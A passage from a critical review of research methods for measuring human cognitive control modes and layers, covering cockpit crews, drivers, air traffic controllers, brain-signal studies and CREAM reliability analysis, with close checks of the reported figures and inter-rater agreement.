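| 109 | 3 | 49 | 5/19 = 0.26 | 17/19 = 0.89 |
| 103 | 2 | 106 | 3/47 = 0.06 | 31/47 = 0.66 |
| 107 | 2 | 31 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| 110 | 2 | 42 | 5/19 = 0.26 | 12/19 = 0.63 |

Crews 109 and 110, both in the lower-scoring group, had a higher goal-setting ratio than three of the four crews in the higher-scoring group. This is partly obscured in the original table, which prints 0.2 for crew 109 and 0.25 for crew 110. The table's figures for crew 109 are also inconsistent, since the four layers add up to 49 activities but the printed total is 48. If the crew had four goal-setting activities instead of five, its ratio would be 0.21, still higher than those of crews 102 and 108.

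The goal-setting ratios give some support to the claimed tendency. The three lowest all belong to lower-scoring crews, and the highest belongs to crew 106, which carried out all six items. Comparing each of the four higher-scoring crews with each of the five lower-scoring ones, the higher-scoring crew has the larger ratio in 14 of 20 comparisons. The evidence for regulating is weaker, since the higher-scoring crew has the smaller ratio in only 12 of the 20, and the smallest ratio of all belongs to crew 107, which scored two. Woltjer and colleagues may have based their conclusion on the complete expert ratings, which the paper does not print for the A330 crews, and the tendency could be clearer there.

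A ratio of counts also doesn't show what the crew decided. One crew might consider Brussels once, see that the weather is better there and go. Another might discuss where to land five times without deciding. The second crew would have more goal-setting activities, but most of them would be a sign of trouble.

### Counting movement between layers

Woltjer and colleagues' most useful idea is that good control depends on how well the layers connect, not on how much a crew does on each. However, they judged this connection by reading the charts and summarising each crew's pattern in a phrase. They do not report how many times crews moved from one layer to another, so readers cannot check how large the difference was between better- and worse-rated crews.

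Moves between layers would be easy to count from the coded timelines, but comparing crews would require a baseline. If crew 106's activities were shuffled into random order, 69% of the steps from one activity to the next would change layer. For crew 107, the figure would be 55%, because nearly two thirds of its activities were planning. A fair measure would therefore compare each crew's actual moves with the number expected from its own mix of activities.

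Even then, the activities before and after a change of layer are not always related. A pilot who discusses the weather at Brussels and then adjusts the speed has moved from planning to tracking, but the adjustment may have nothing to do with the discussion. To measure follow-through, raters would have to link each decision to the action that carried it out, and each important observation to the discussion it prompted. They could then report the share of decisions the crew acted on and how long the crew took to act. Crew 5's long discussion of the engines would show up as missing or late decisions, and crew 12's quick responses as actions that nobody checked.

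## Drivers and traffic controllers: think-aloud reports and timeline notation

Pilots have to talk to each other to fly, so researchers can code what they say. A driver alone in a car usually says nothing, and a traffic controller may check several aircraft before speaking to one. To study layers of control, researchers have to get drivers and controllers to talk, or infer from other evidence what they perceived and decided.

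Hollnagel and colleagues used the four layers to describe driving. Woltjer and colleagues list Renner and Johansson's 2006 paper on driver coordination in complex traffic as one of the later applications of Hollnagel's models. The layers suit this subject because other drivers can disrupt control at any layer, from holding the lane to following the route.

### What thinking aloud leaves out

In a think-aloud study, researchers divide the transcript into short statements and assign each to a category. If the categories were control layers, "I'll leave at the next exit because of the queue" would count as monitoring, and "I'm dropping back to let him in" as regulating.

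Drivers would say very little about tracking. Skilled drivers steer with almost no attention, so they have little to report, and speech is too slow to keep up with their steering. The drivers in *That's a bit of a tight squeeze!* (Youssef, Waterson and Plant, 2025) spoke at an average of 138 words a minute, or 2.3 a second. Saying "correcting slightly to the left" would take about two seconds at that rate, while a tracking action typically lasts less than one. A chart of statements per layer would therefore show hardly any tracking, even though drivers track continuously.

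Sensors can record steering and pedal movements instead, but the layers are then measured in different units. A thousand steering readings and three remarks about the route do not show that a driver was mostly occupied with steering.

Targeting is also easy to miss because drivers usually choose their destination before they set off. In Youssef and colleagues' study, the researchers had also fixed the route, and one of them gave directions from the passenger seat. This made the drives comparable but removed most targeting decisions and some monitoring decisions.

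Talking may also change how people drive, either by taking attention away from a difficult manoeuvre or by making drivers more careful because they have to name each hazard. The researcher in the passenger seat reminded drivers to "keep talking" after long pauses, but a driver may fall silent because the road has become demanding. Youssef and colleagues note that their drivers spoke at a normal rate, which shows that they could keep talking, but they may still have driven differently than they would have in silence. To find out, researchers could have the same people drive the route with and without talking, in varying order, and compare their speed, lane position and glances.

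### Coding what drivers said on narrow roads

Youssef and colleagues studied what happens when two vehicles meet where parked cars or traffic-calming measures leave room for only one. Nine people drove their own cars around a 7.3-mile route in Southampton, which took about half an hour. A camera on the windscreen recorded the road and the driver's voice. Afterwards, the drivers watched clips of their encounters and answered questions about their decisions.

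The researchers sorted statements using Neisser's perceptual cycle, not control layers. Their categories were information from the world, schemas (what the driver already knows or expects) and actions. Each of Hollnagel's layers is a loop with its own information, understanding and action, so a statement's category does not identify its layer. For example, the researchers gave "Just accelerating slowly" as an example of an action, but it would be tracking if the driver was returning to a chosen speed, and regulating if the driver had just chosen a new speed to reach a gap before the other car.

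The transcripts came to about 45,000 words, divided into segments of a sentence or less. Someone from outside the project, trained in the coding scheme, coded 10% of the material. The two coders agreed on 88.2% of it, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From the two published figures, chance agreement works out to about 26%. The measured agreement is a better check than the gas-network researchers' rank correlation or the cockpit researchers' consensus, because it shows how often a newcomer to the project chose the same category.

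The agreement figure covers the broader themes, such as "right of way schema" and "give way gaps". Youssef and colleagues organise their main results by finer categories, such as whether a driver was assessing the other vehicle or the width of the road, and do not report agreement on those. The shares of speech coded as world, schema and action add up to 116%, so some speech must have had more than one code. Standard kappa allows only one code per item, and the researchers do not explain how they handled the overlap.

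The agreement might not carry over to control layers, where coders also have to judge an action's purpose. Agreement would need to be measured separately in a study of layers.

The training may also have influenced what the drivers said. It lasted about 25 minutes and included an explanation of the perceptual cycle, to give drivers a structure for talking. Someone who has just learned that thinking consists of information, schemas and actions may produce statements that fit those categories. A study that taught drivers the four layers first would have the same weakness, since the drivers might think they were supposed to mention all four.

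While driving, drivers talked mostly about what they saw and did, but in the interviews they talked more about expectations and past experience. The interviews may recover reasons that people have no time to explain at the wheel. But interviewers asked directly about experience and expectations, which explains some of the difference. By the time they were interviewed, the drivers also knew how each encounter had ended.

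The video showed how often people departed from the rules that drivers described, which a transcript alone would not have shown. Drivers expected whoever had parked cars on their side to give way. But in 32% of encounters at places narrowed on one side only, the oncoming driver went first even though their side was blocked. Some of these drivers may have arrived earlier.

### When the car does part of the driving

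Automation makes it harder to say which layers a driver is working on. In their master's thesis, *In the middle of the Loop, Adjusted-ECOM*, Andersson and Szaló (2015) adapted the extended control model to highly automated vehicles. They divided the driving tasks on each layer between the driver and the automation, using an industry standard for levels of vehicle automation. They considered an agent out of the loop on a task if it could not provide the inputs the task required. A driver could therefore be out of the loop on one layer but in control on another.

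They tried the model with professional truck drivers in a simulator and reported that they could use it to identify when and why drivers were out of the loop. This is more useful than only judging whether a driver is paying attention, since a driver who has lost track of the route needs different help from one who has lost track of the car ahead. But explaining a moment in the model's terms doesn't show that the driver was actually out of the loop then. A stronger test would be to ask drivers to take over at moments when the model classifies them as in or out of the loop on a given layer, and see whether their performance on that layer differs.

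Response times alone can mislead, because what happens on one layer may depend on a choice made on another. *Automation and the nature of driving*, a thesis from Lund University, examines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down for traffic ahead. Drivers in a simulator responded more slowly with automation than without it, but drivers in a field test responded faster to a car cutting in when the cruise control was on. The thesis suggests that drivers on real roads chose when to use it, and so used it in different circumstances from those in the simulator. If so, their good response times partly reflected a sensible decision made minutes earlier, which is not captured by timing responses from the cut-in.

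Spoken commentary could help reveal such decisions. Banks and Stanton (2015), in *Discovering driver-vehicle coordination problems in future automated control systems*, used drivers' commentaries to look for problems between people and automation. Commentary covers only the human half of the joint system, so researchers have to get the car's decisions from its logs and then need a way to put both on the same timeline.

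### Six levels on a timeline

Lundberg and Johansson developed the Joint Control Framework for this purpose. An analyst starts with process mapping, deciding which processes to include and who or what controls each one. An air traffic controller with two approaching aircraft has two processes to manage, and may combine them into one plan. When a ground-proximity system issues a "pull up" warning, Lundberg and Johansson treat the system as the controller and the pilot as the one being controlled, because the pilot has no real alternative to obeying.

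The analyst then describes the work on six levels of abstraction, called levels of autonomy in cognitive control. The table below gives Lundberg and Johansson's comparison of these levels with Hollnagel's layers. Most of the examples come from *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025).

| Level | What it concerns | Nearest control layer | Example from air traffic control |
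|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | None | Two aircraft are in conflict |
| 5. Effects | What the work should achieve | Targeting | Safe and efficient traffic |
| 4. Values | Priorities and degrees of success | Targeting | Putting safety before efficiency |
| 3. Generic | A plan that could be used again | Monitoring | The procedure for taking over an aircraft from another sector |
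| 2. Implementation | Fitting the plan to this case | Regulating | A route that suits this aircraft's weight and turning radius |
| 1. Physical | Objects and physical actions | Tracking | An aircraft's altitude; speaking an instruction over the radio |

The levels match the control layers only approximately. Speaking an instruction over the radio is on level 1 here, and the layer nearest to level 1 is tracking, but Woltjer and colleagues coded a clearance to turn immediately as regulating. Lundberg and Johansson also call levels 3 and 4 the "what" of a system and levels 1 and 2 the "how" in one table, but swap the labels in another. Researchers therefore can't directly convert a count of activities per level into a count per layer.

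The last step is the Score, a timeline that looks a little like sheet music, with six parallel lines, one for each level. The analyst marks when someone perceives something, makes a decision or acts, and can show the automation's steps in the same way.

The Score can show a mismatch between a decision and the controls available to carry it out. Suppose an operator makes a level 4 decision about how to balance safety against efficiency. If a lever sets that balance directly, the action is also on level 4. If the lever only changes the speed of one vehicle, the action is on level 1, and the operator has to work out which speeds would produce the desired balance.

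### A landing clearance, step by step

Lundberg and Johansson demonstrate the method with a controller in a simulated airport tower who clears an aircraft to land. The numbers in brackets are the levels.

| Step | What the controller perceives | What the controller decides | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Identify the aircraft | Its position and call sign on the radar (1) | It is ready to land (6) | Nothing yet |
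| B. Check the wind | The current wind (1) | Whether the wind fits the plan for the landing (3) | Tells the pilot the wind (1) |
| C. Check the runway | Several places along the runway (1) | To check whether the runway is clear (2), then that the aircraft can land (6) | Gives the clearance (3) and says which runway is clear (1) |

Everything the controller perceives is on level 1, while the decisions are on levels 2, 3 and 6. The equipment provides positions and readings, and the controller has to work out what they mean. The order of the points can also indicate the type of control. In step C, the controller decides to check the runway and then looks at it, which Lundberg and Johansson interpret as feedforward control. In step B, the decision follows the wind reading, which is closer to feedback control.

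Some of these points are much easier to observe than others. A recording can capture the controller's words to the pilot, and an eye tracker can show a look at the runway. Nobody can see the decision that the aircraft is ready to land, so the analyst must infer it from what comes before and after. Lundberg and Johansson accept that this inference can fail, because different tasks may involve the same pattern of looking.

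Their two accounts of step A differ. In the walkthrough, the controller goes straight from the aircraft's position on level 1 to the decision on level 6. In a later discussion of the same step, the controller first recognises on level 2 that the aircraft's progress makes it ready to land. Both versions are plausible, but they would produce different timelines.

An action can also show which checks should have come before it. Lundberg and Johansson suggest that when a controller gives a landing clearance, a computer could search the eye-tracking record for a scan of the runway. This would measure how often controllers gave a clearance without the required check, but it would not prove that a controller who looked at the runway had noticed a vehicle on it.

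### Timelines for systems that do not exist yet

The Score was also applied to a proposed system for managing drones over a city. A coloured map shows congestion. When the operator sets a congestion limit, the system allows fewer drones to take off, and the operator watches the map to see the effect. Perception, decision and action are all on level 4, so the operator doesn't have to translate between levels. Without the map, the operator would have to judge congestion from the positions of individual drones.

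*Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (2021) describes the development of such a design in more detail. Four people, most of whom worked with air traffic control, discussed possible problems in a workshop, and the researchers turned these into scenarios. Five people with experience of air traffic control later reviewed one scenario and watched a demonstration in a simulator. The researchers then placed the operator's perceptions, decisions and actions on a Score, taking the exact times from a recording of the simulation. The Score shows the operator's side of the interaction but leaves out how the automation reached its decisions.

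This kind of Score describes what an operator is supposed to do. It can help designers notice that a decision requires information the screen does not show. Because its points are not taken from any operator's performance, it cannot show how often real operators would miss that information, even if every point has an exact time.

In 2025, Lundberg, Klang and colleagues used the six levels to describe a digital assistant for controllers who manage aircraft between airports. Two controllers tested two versions in a simulator, and a slightly larger group discussed them. The group thought an assistant could coordinate a route near the border with another sector. They were more doubtful about letting it resolve conflicts between one flight and three others, because any of the aircraft might request a new route and the group did not know how the assistant would respond. They also worried about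 losing their own skills if it handled most conflicts and handed back only the difficult ones.

During the workshop, the group designed a third version, for a flight from Norway to Poland that cannot take a direct route at first because of a restricted area. The controller would ask the assistant to keep checking the direct route and report when it was free, which could take half an hour. The assistant would then open a tool that detects conflicts with other aircraft, and the controller would spend about ten seconds checking the result. Controllers trusted the assistant to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts.

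In the framework's terms, the assistant takes over repeated checking on level 2 to reduce the controller's workload, which belongs on level 4. Lundberg and colleagues did not measure workload, so their study does not show whether the assistant reduces it. A controller might save half an hour of checking but spend some of that time wondering whether the assistant was still working. Comparing controllers' workload with and without the assistant, in the same traffic, would show whether the assistant reduces it.

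### A ship that missed its turn

Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, applied the framework to existing jobs in air, sea and rail traffic. The events that interested them were rare and hard to produce on demand, so they asked experienced operators to reconstruct typical events in workshops rather than observe them at work. The workshops involved three experts from shipping, three from rail and two from aviation.

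In the maritime scenario, a ship misses a turn in a channel and heads towards shallow water. The operator's display shows this, but the operator, who has had a distracting telephone call, doesn't notice until returning to the general traffic picture. The operator then has to contact the vessels involved to find out what is happening. Swedish vessel traffic services can give information and advice but cannot order a ship to turn, so the operator and the crew need to reach a shared understanding of the problem.

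The experts spent ten minutes writing their decisions, actions and information needs on sticky notes. They then arranged the notes on a shared timeline, with a moderator's help, and placed them roughly on the six levels. The researchers later refined the placement and drew separate timelines for general monitoring and for the ship that needed attention. They called the work on that ship a "process-in-focus".

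Separating general monitoring from a process-in-focus exposes a problem that a count of activities per level could hide. An operator may handle one ship very well and, for that reason, fail to notice another. The researchers concluded that moving between the two was the core difficulty in all three kinds of traffic. In the rail scenario, the controller learned of the problem only when a driver called after stopping at a red signal. In the aviation scenario, a conflict-detection tool had displayed the conflict before the controller noticed it.

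This similarity partly results from how the researchers chose the scenarios. They had used an earlier workshop to find a problem that all three kinds of traffic shared, so late detection was to be expected in each. The differences after detection are more informative. The air and rail controllers could act quickly, while the maritime operator first had to question the ships.

Lundberg and colleagues also say that the maritime operator spent the longest time away from general monitoring. This is plausible given the conversations with the ships, but it is based on the experts' reconstruction of one event in each kind of traffic. The workshops were not designed to establish exact times, and the timelines use different scales.

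The notation could still help measure how long operators take to detect a deviation. The researchers marked both when a deviation became visible and when the operator understood it. In a simulator, the ship's track would show when the deviation became visible, and the operator's radio call would give the latest time at which the operator could have understood it. If a ship left its route at 10:02 and the operator called at 10:05, detection took at most three minutes. Researchers could then test whether a new display shortened that delay without making operators slower to notice other ships.

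### Whether two analysts would draw the same timeline

None of these studies shows that independent analysts would produce the same Score. Lundberg and Johansson said in their original paper that they had not measured how difficult the framework was to use or validated it in a completed design project. In the study of air, sea and rail traffic, each timeline was refined separately by a researcher with expertise in that kind of traffic, and an expert in the method then discussed doubtful levels with them. That discussion probably made the timelines more consistent, but some of the differences between the three kinds of traffic could still come from differences between the analysts.

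Testing agreement on a Score is harder than testing it on already separated sentences, because analysts must also decide how many points to mark. Suppose one analyst marks ten points in a landing and another marks twelve. Eight events appear in both sets, and the analysts put six of those on the same level, so they agree on the level of 75% of the events they both marked. But they marked 14 different events in total and agree fully on only six, or 43%. Reporting only the 75% figure would make the method look much more reliable than it was.

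Researchers could have two trained analysts analyse the same recordings separately, then report how well they agree on which events occurred, when, and at which level. Agreement would probably be highest for spoken instructions and lowest for unspoken decisions such as "ready to land". If so, researchers could use the observable points as measurements and treat the rest of the Score as interpretation.

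## Inferring the control mode from brain signals or working conditions

Most measures of control modes and layers depend on a coder's or participant's judgement. Researchers might instead infer the control mode from a forehead sensor that records brain signals while people work, or from a rating of working conditions before they start.

### Fuel tanks and blood flow

In *Cognitive Control Modes and Mental Workload* (2020), Rauffet, Said and colleagues had 20 male students, aged 18 to 21, use MATB-II, a simulator in which people do several flying tasks at once. The main task was to keep two steadily draining fuel tanks at about 2,500 units each by pumping in fuel from other tanks. The pumps sometimes broke down.

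After training, each student did three seven-minute runs. The first had only the fuel task. The second added spotting abnormal readings and pressing a key within 30 seconds, and the third added keeping a target centred. In every run, a long pump failure made the last four minutes harder than the first three.

The researchers gave each of these periods one mode, based on the fuel levels.

| Mode | Rule |
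|---|---|
| Strategic | Both tanks stay between 2,000 and 3,000, and at least one peaks above 2,750 |
| Tactical | Both tanks stay between 2,000 and 2,750 |
| Opportunistic | At least one tank falls to between 1,950 and 2,000 before the student acts |
| Scrambled | At least one tank falls below 1,950 or rises above 3,050 before the student acts |

The rules do not cover how much time students had or how far ahead they acted, although time is central to Hollnagel's model. A high fuel level counts as a sign of foresight, presumably because spare fuel protects against a pump failure. But the students were told to keep both tanks at 2,500. A student who planned every pump change and held both tanks at exactly 2,500 would count as tactical, while one who forgot a running pump until a tank reached 2,800 would count as strategic. The rules also cover only the fuel task, so a student could get a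 high mode by neglecting the second task, as the researchers acknowledge.

Students were tactical in 26 of the 56 easier periods but in only 3 of the 56 harder ones. Scrambled periods rose from 4 to 15, and strategic ones from 23 to 28. Rauffet and colleagues suggest that people move between modes linearly, from one mode to a neighbouring one, as in the gas-network study. Their data support this only weakly. Of the 30 changes of mode within a run, 21 were between neighbouring modes, compared with about 19 expected if students leaving a mode were equally likely to enter any of the other three. However, the researchers recorded only one code for every three or four minutes, so they could have missed a mode that a student passed through.

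### What the brain signal distinguished

Near-infrared sensors measured oxygenated blood in the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning and attention. The level usually rises when brain tissue is more active. It was lower in tactical periods than in the others. The researchers reported results for seven of the eight channels, comparing tactical control with each of the three other modes, and 18 of these 21 differences were significant.

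They call tactical control the most efficient mode because it combined satisfactory performance with the lowest mental strain. They counted a period as tactical only if the tanks stayed within limits, so performance in tactical periods was satisfactory by definition.

The researchers do not report whether the signal differed among the other three modes, so a high reading could mean that a student was losing control or that the student was planning further ahead. They propose a system that detects when operators leave the tactical mode and helps them return to it. Such a system might interrupt an operator who was thinking particularly carefully.

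They did not train a classifier, so the study gives no accuracy figure, but their estimates allow a rough calculation. On the channel with the clearest differences, compared with tactical periods, the signal was 0.63 units higher in strategic periods and 1.08 units higher in scrambled ones. Other factors made readings from the same student vary with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Suppose a researcher knew a student's normal level exactly and used this channel alone to tell two equally common modes apart. The researcher would be right about 70% of the time for tactical and strategic control and about 82% for tactical and scrambled control, compared with 50% by guessing. Combining channels might improve accuracy, but differences between students were about ten times as large as the variation within one student, so a reading from a new person would mean little without a personal baseline.

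### Mode or workload?

The signal may track workload instead of the control mode. The researchers chose it as an indicator of mental strain, and on two channels it also rose when students had to keep the target centred. In the published counts, the modes differed greatly in how many of their periods came from the harder part of a run. The last column gives the average of the researchers' estimates over the seven channels.

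| Mode | Share of periods from the harder part | Average signal above the tactical level |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | 10% | 0 |
| Strategic | 55% | 0.71 |
| Opportunistic | 77% | 0.82 |
| Scrambled | 79% | 0.87 |

The signal rises in the same order as the share of harder periods, as a measure of workload would. The harder part of each run always came second, so a gradual drift in the signal during the run could also have contributed to the rise.

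Some evidence goes against this explanation. The researchers used a procedure that drops predictors that add little. For all seven channels, it kept the control mode and dropped the difficulty of the fuel task. Heart-rate variability, by contrast, fell when the task became harder but had no separate relation to the mode. However, when two predictors overlap this much, such a procedure can easily keep the wrong one. A better check would compare the 26 tactical periods with the 23 strategic ones from the easier parts alone, but the researchers don't report it.

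They also found no significant differences in deoxygenated blood, which usually falls when brain tissue becomes more active. That drop is smaller and harder to detect, but since they didn't find it, changes in breathing or blood pressure could have caused part of the effect.

In the 2024 experiment *Cognitive control and mental workload in multitasking*, pupil and gaze measurements also indicated less effort under tactical control than under scrambled control. But even if the modes reliably differ in effort, a high reading does not identify the mode, because a difficult task can also demand effort from someone whose control is orderly.

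### Brain activity in air traffic controllers

Borghini, Aricò and colleagues (2017), in *EEG-Based Cognitive Control Behaviour Assessment*, tested a classifier on data it had not been trained on. They recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) from 15 expert air traffic controllers and 22 final-year students during a 45-minute simulation in Toulouse, although their abstract describes all 37 as professional controllers.

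The study used Jens Rasmussen's three categories of behaviour: skill-based (automatic), rule-based (following a known procedure) and knowledge-based (working out an unfamiliar problem). These categories describe how people find the next action, not how orderly their control is. A controller who works through an unfamiliar problem calmly and one who tries things at random are both showing knowledge-based behaviour. The study therefore cannot validate a measure of Hollnagel's modes, although it shows what such a measure might look like.

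The researchers put two events of each kind in the simulation. In one skill event, the controller measured the distance between two aircraft on the screen. In the rule events, a pilot asked for a new altitude that would bring the aircraft into conflict with another. In one knowledge event, a pilot reported avoiding an aircraft that did not appear on the controller's radar.

For the experts, the researchers trained the classifier on one event of each kind and tested it on the other three, then swapped the sets. The classifier distinguished all three pairs of categories better than it did with shuffled labels (p<0.002). Simple averages of the brain rhythms had not separated rule-based from knowledge-based behaviour. Most of the students missed the first knowledge-based event, so for them the researchers could test the classifier only on skill-based versus rule-based behaviour. Elsewhere in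 the paper, the researchers report that every controller carried out all six events correctly.

Borghini and colleagues describe the assessment as highly reliable, but a classifier can do significantly better than chance and still be wrong too often to be useful. They give the assessment's accuracy only in charts.

The labels are another weakness because they describe the events rather than what the controllers did. In one of the skill events, an expert handed the controller written instructions, while the rule events began with a radio call, so the classifier may have partly distinguished reading from listening. The researchers sensibly excluded brain areas involved in movement and placed events in both light and medium traffic. But the frontal rhythm they used also rises with workload, and dealing with an aircraft missing from the radar probably takes more effort than measuring a distance.

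### From nine working conditions to a mode

Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), published in 1998, is a form of human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make errors that matter for safety. It doesn't require recording the person at work. In the basic version, an analyst rates nine working conditions, counts how many improve reliability and how many reduce it, and looks up the two counts on a diagram to find the likely control mode. Each mode has a range of probabilities that an action will fail.

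| Control mode | Probability that an action fails |
|---|---|
| Strategic | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | 0.1 to 1 |

According to Bedford and Bayley (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability*, Hollnagel offered these numbers as plausible, not definitive.

In *Modifying a method for human reliability assessment based on CREAM-BN*, Shirali, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2019) applied the method to four jobs at a petrochemical plant in Iran. The table below shows how the researchers rated the nine conditions for the head of control.

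| Condition | Improves reliability | No significant effect | Reduces reliability | Head of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Very efficient | Efficient | Inefficient or deficient | No effect |
| Working conditions | Advantageous | Compatible | Incompatible | No effect |
| Interface and support | Supportive | Adequate or tolerable | Inappropriate | No effect |
| Procedures and plans | Appropriate | Acceptable | Inappropriate | No effect |
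| Simultaneous goals | – | Within capacity | More than capacity | Reduces |
| Available time | Adequate | Temporarily inadequate | Continuously inadequate | Reduces |
| Time of day | – | Day | Night | No effect |
| Training and experience | Adequate, high experience | Adequate, limited experience | Inadequate | No effect |
| Crew collaboration | Very efficient | Efficient or inefficient | Deficient | Improves |

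Before counting the conditions that reduce or improve reliability, the analyst adjusts some that depend on others. For example, crew collaboration that would otherwise have no effect counts as reducing reliability if organisation and training both reduce it. *Human reliability analysis of high-temperature molten metal operation based on fuzzy CREAM* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) sets out these rules for a steelworks. The rules don't change the ratings for the head of control, for whom two conditions reduce reliability and one improves it. This gives tactical control and an error probability between 0.001 and 0.1.

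This result fits poorly with the contextual control model. The head of control has "continuously inadequate" time and more goals than one person can handle. In Hollnagel and Woods's table of the modes, inadequate time is a sign of scrambled control. The result from CREAM differs because shortage of time is only one of its nine conditions and has no more weight than working at night.

### Uncertain ratings at the petrochemical plant

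An analyst may not be sure whether time is "temporarily" or "continuously" inadequate. Shirali and colleagues gave 60 employees a 70-item questionnaire, turned their ratings into scores, mostly from 0 to 100, and split each score between neighbouring levels. The head of control scored 16.5 for available time, which they treated as 80% continuously inadequate and 20% temporarily inadequate. This split does not follow from the ranges they print for the levels, which would make the score entirely "continuously inadequate".

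A Bayesian network, a model that combines linked probabilities, then worked out how likely each mode was given the split ratings. For the head of control, it gave 62% tactical, 37% opportunistic and 1% scrambled. The researchers multiplied each share by a typical error probability for that mode and added the results:

0.618 × 0.01 + 0.367 × 0.0708 + 0.0145 × 0.316 = 0.037

The basic method gave a single value of 0.01 for this job. Most of the increase comes from the 37% chance of opportunistic control. These percentages describe uncertainty about the ratings, not how the head of control divides a shift between modes. The ratings also did not separate day shifts from night shifts. The unit had three shifts of about eight hours each, but all four jobs have a time of day of 14.0 (2 p.m.), which the researchers treated as 80% day and 20% night.

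The final error probability is less precise than it looks. For the board operator, the published shares give about 0.059 by the same formula, but the researchers report 0.08. The result also depends on the formula. Wu and colleagues rated a worker transporting molten iron as 90.5% tactical, 8.9% strategic and 0.6% opportunistic, and converted this to an error probability of 0.0043. Shirali and colleagues' formula would give more than twice that, 0.0095, for the same shares.

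Shirali and colleagues treat the similarity between their results and those of basic CREAM as partial validation. Both calculations start from the same questionnaire and use the same diagram, so they could agree even if neither described how the staff worked.

### Predictions compared with behaviour

CREAM predicts a person's control mode from the working conditions, without observing how the person works. It therefore gives the same answer for any two people whose conditions are rated the same way, even if one works methodically and the other panics. In a study by Woltjer and colleagues, Boeing 747 crews all faced the same failures, but their rated modes ranged from scrambled to strategic. Some of CREAM's nine conditions, such as crew collaboration, could have differed between crews, but an analyst would have had to rate them before the flight to predict the different modes.

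A test of the predicted modes would also have to account for how often CREAM predicts each one. Bedford and Bayley worked through all 31,104 combinations of ratings and found that 52% led to tactical control, 37% to opportunistic, about 7% to scrambled and 4% to strategic. Real workplaces do not produce every combination equally often, but a method that mostly predicts tactical or opportunistic control would still agree fairly often with observers who mostly record those modes, as the fire-service researchers did.

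The error probabilities are no easier to test, because their ranges overlap. If operators made errors in 5% of their actions, that would fit both tactical and opportunistic control. Bedford and Bayley also compared the basic method with CREAM's extended version, which estimates a probability for each of 13 ways an action can fail. On average, almost 70% of these probabilities fell within the range for the mode the basic method predicted, but all 13 did so in less than 1% of combinations.

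Hollnagel, Kaarstad and Lee (1999), in *Error mode prediction*, used CREAM to predict the mistakes operators would make with alarm systems, and were right in over 70% of cases. An "error mode" is a way of failing, not a control mode, so this result does not show that CREAM can predict how orderly someone's control will be.

*A Simulator Study of CREAM to Predict Cognitive Errors* (2003) describes a stricter test at Halden in Norway. The researchers predicted the most likely kind of error at several points in two difficult fault scenarios, then ran each scenario 15 times with different operators. The people who scored the errors knew nothing substantive about the experiment beforehand, which reduced the risk that the predictions would bias their scoring. Some predictions were correct, but the results were generally less encouraging than those of an earlier study there. The researchers concluded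 that this kind of analysis needed further development before it could be reliable and valid.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also included CREAM in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), which compared several methods' predictions of how likely crews were to fail particular tasks, and what made those tasks difficult, with how real control-room crews performed in the Halden simulator. A direct test of CREAM's control modes would need observers to code the crews' modes without knowing CREAM's predictions.

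Hollnagel no longer supports the method. In a note added in 2012 to the online introduction *CREAM*, Hollnagel calls the method obsolete for three reasons: it concentrates on how actions fail instead of how performance varies, it treats people as a separate component of the system, and it indirectly supports the idea of "error", which Hollnagel considers theoretically empty. Treating people separately also conflicts with the idea of a joint cognitive system. The petrochemical and steelworks studies appeared years after this note.

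## How reliable and valid the measures are

Most measures of control modes and control layers depend on somebody's judgement. The table below compares the main studies by who made that judgement, how they checked it, and whether the result was related to performance.

| Study | Measure | Judge | Coding interval | Evidence of reliability | Link to performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanton and colleagues, gas network | Control mode | One researcher | One minute | Second coder on 3 of 24 tapes; rank correlation 0.793 | Not tested |
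| Feigh and colleagues, airline scheduling | Control mode | Participants | One run of 3 to 18 minutes | None | Inconsistent |
| Kim and colleagues, air traffic game | Control mode and mental capacity | Participants | One run | Self-report only | Depended on capacity |
| Lindbom and colleagues, fire service | Control mode | One evaluator and the team | Five minutes | No second rater reported | Opinions of instructors and teams only |
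| Woltjer and colleagues, modes | Control mode | Two raters | One activity, such as managing the engines | No agreement figure | Higher modes went with higher expert scores in nine selected crews |
| Woltjer and colleagues, layers | Control layer | Three raters | Each activity | Consensus after discussion | Better-rated crews moved between layers more regularly, but nobody reported a count |
| Youssef and colleagues, driving | Perceptual-cycle category | Researchers | A sentence or less | Outside coder on 10% of the material; kappa 0.84 | Not the study's aim |
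| Lundberg and Johansson, control tower | Level of abstraction | Analysts | Each perception, decision or action | None | None |
| Rauffet and colleagues, fuel tanks | Control mode | Fixed rules | Three or four minutes | Same data always give the same mode | Built into the rules |
| Shirali and colleagues, petrochemical plant | Likely control mode | Employees rating their working conditions | None | Similar result from basic CREAM | No observed behaviour |

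None of these studies shows how often two trained observers would assign the same control mode to the same few minutes of work. Only Youssef and colleagues report how often two coders chose the same category, and their categories were neither control modes nor control layers.

### Correlation, consensus and agreement

Suppose two raters code six intervals, using 1 for scrambled control, 2 for opportunistic, 3 for tactical and 4 for strategic. One rater gives 4, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2 and the other gives 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1. Their rank correlation is 1, the highest possible, because both put the intervals in the same order, but their exact agreement is zero. The first rater coded the team as strategic in a third of the intervals and never as scrambled, while the second coded it as scrambled in a third and never as strategic.

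A milder version of this could have happened in the gas-network study, where a rank correlation is the only evidence of reliability. One researcher coded every tape, so any consistent severity would have affected all four conditions. The finding that some conditions had more orderly control than others could still hold, but the labels might not, because another coder might have called the minutes coded as scrambled opportunistic.

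The second coder also judged only about 40 separate spells of control, because the three tapes contain about 180 minutes and teams changed mode about 12 times an hour. Agreement is counted by the minute, so a ten-minute spell that both coders call tactical counts as ten matches, although those matches are not independent.

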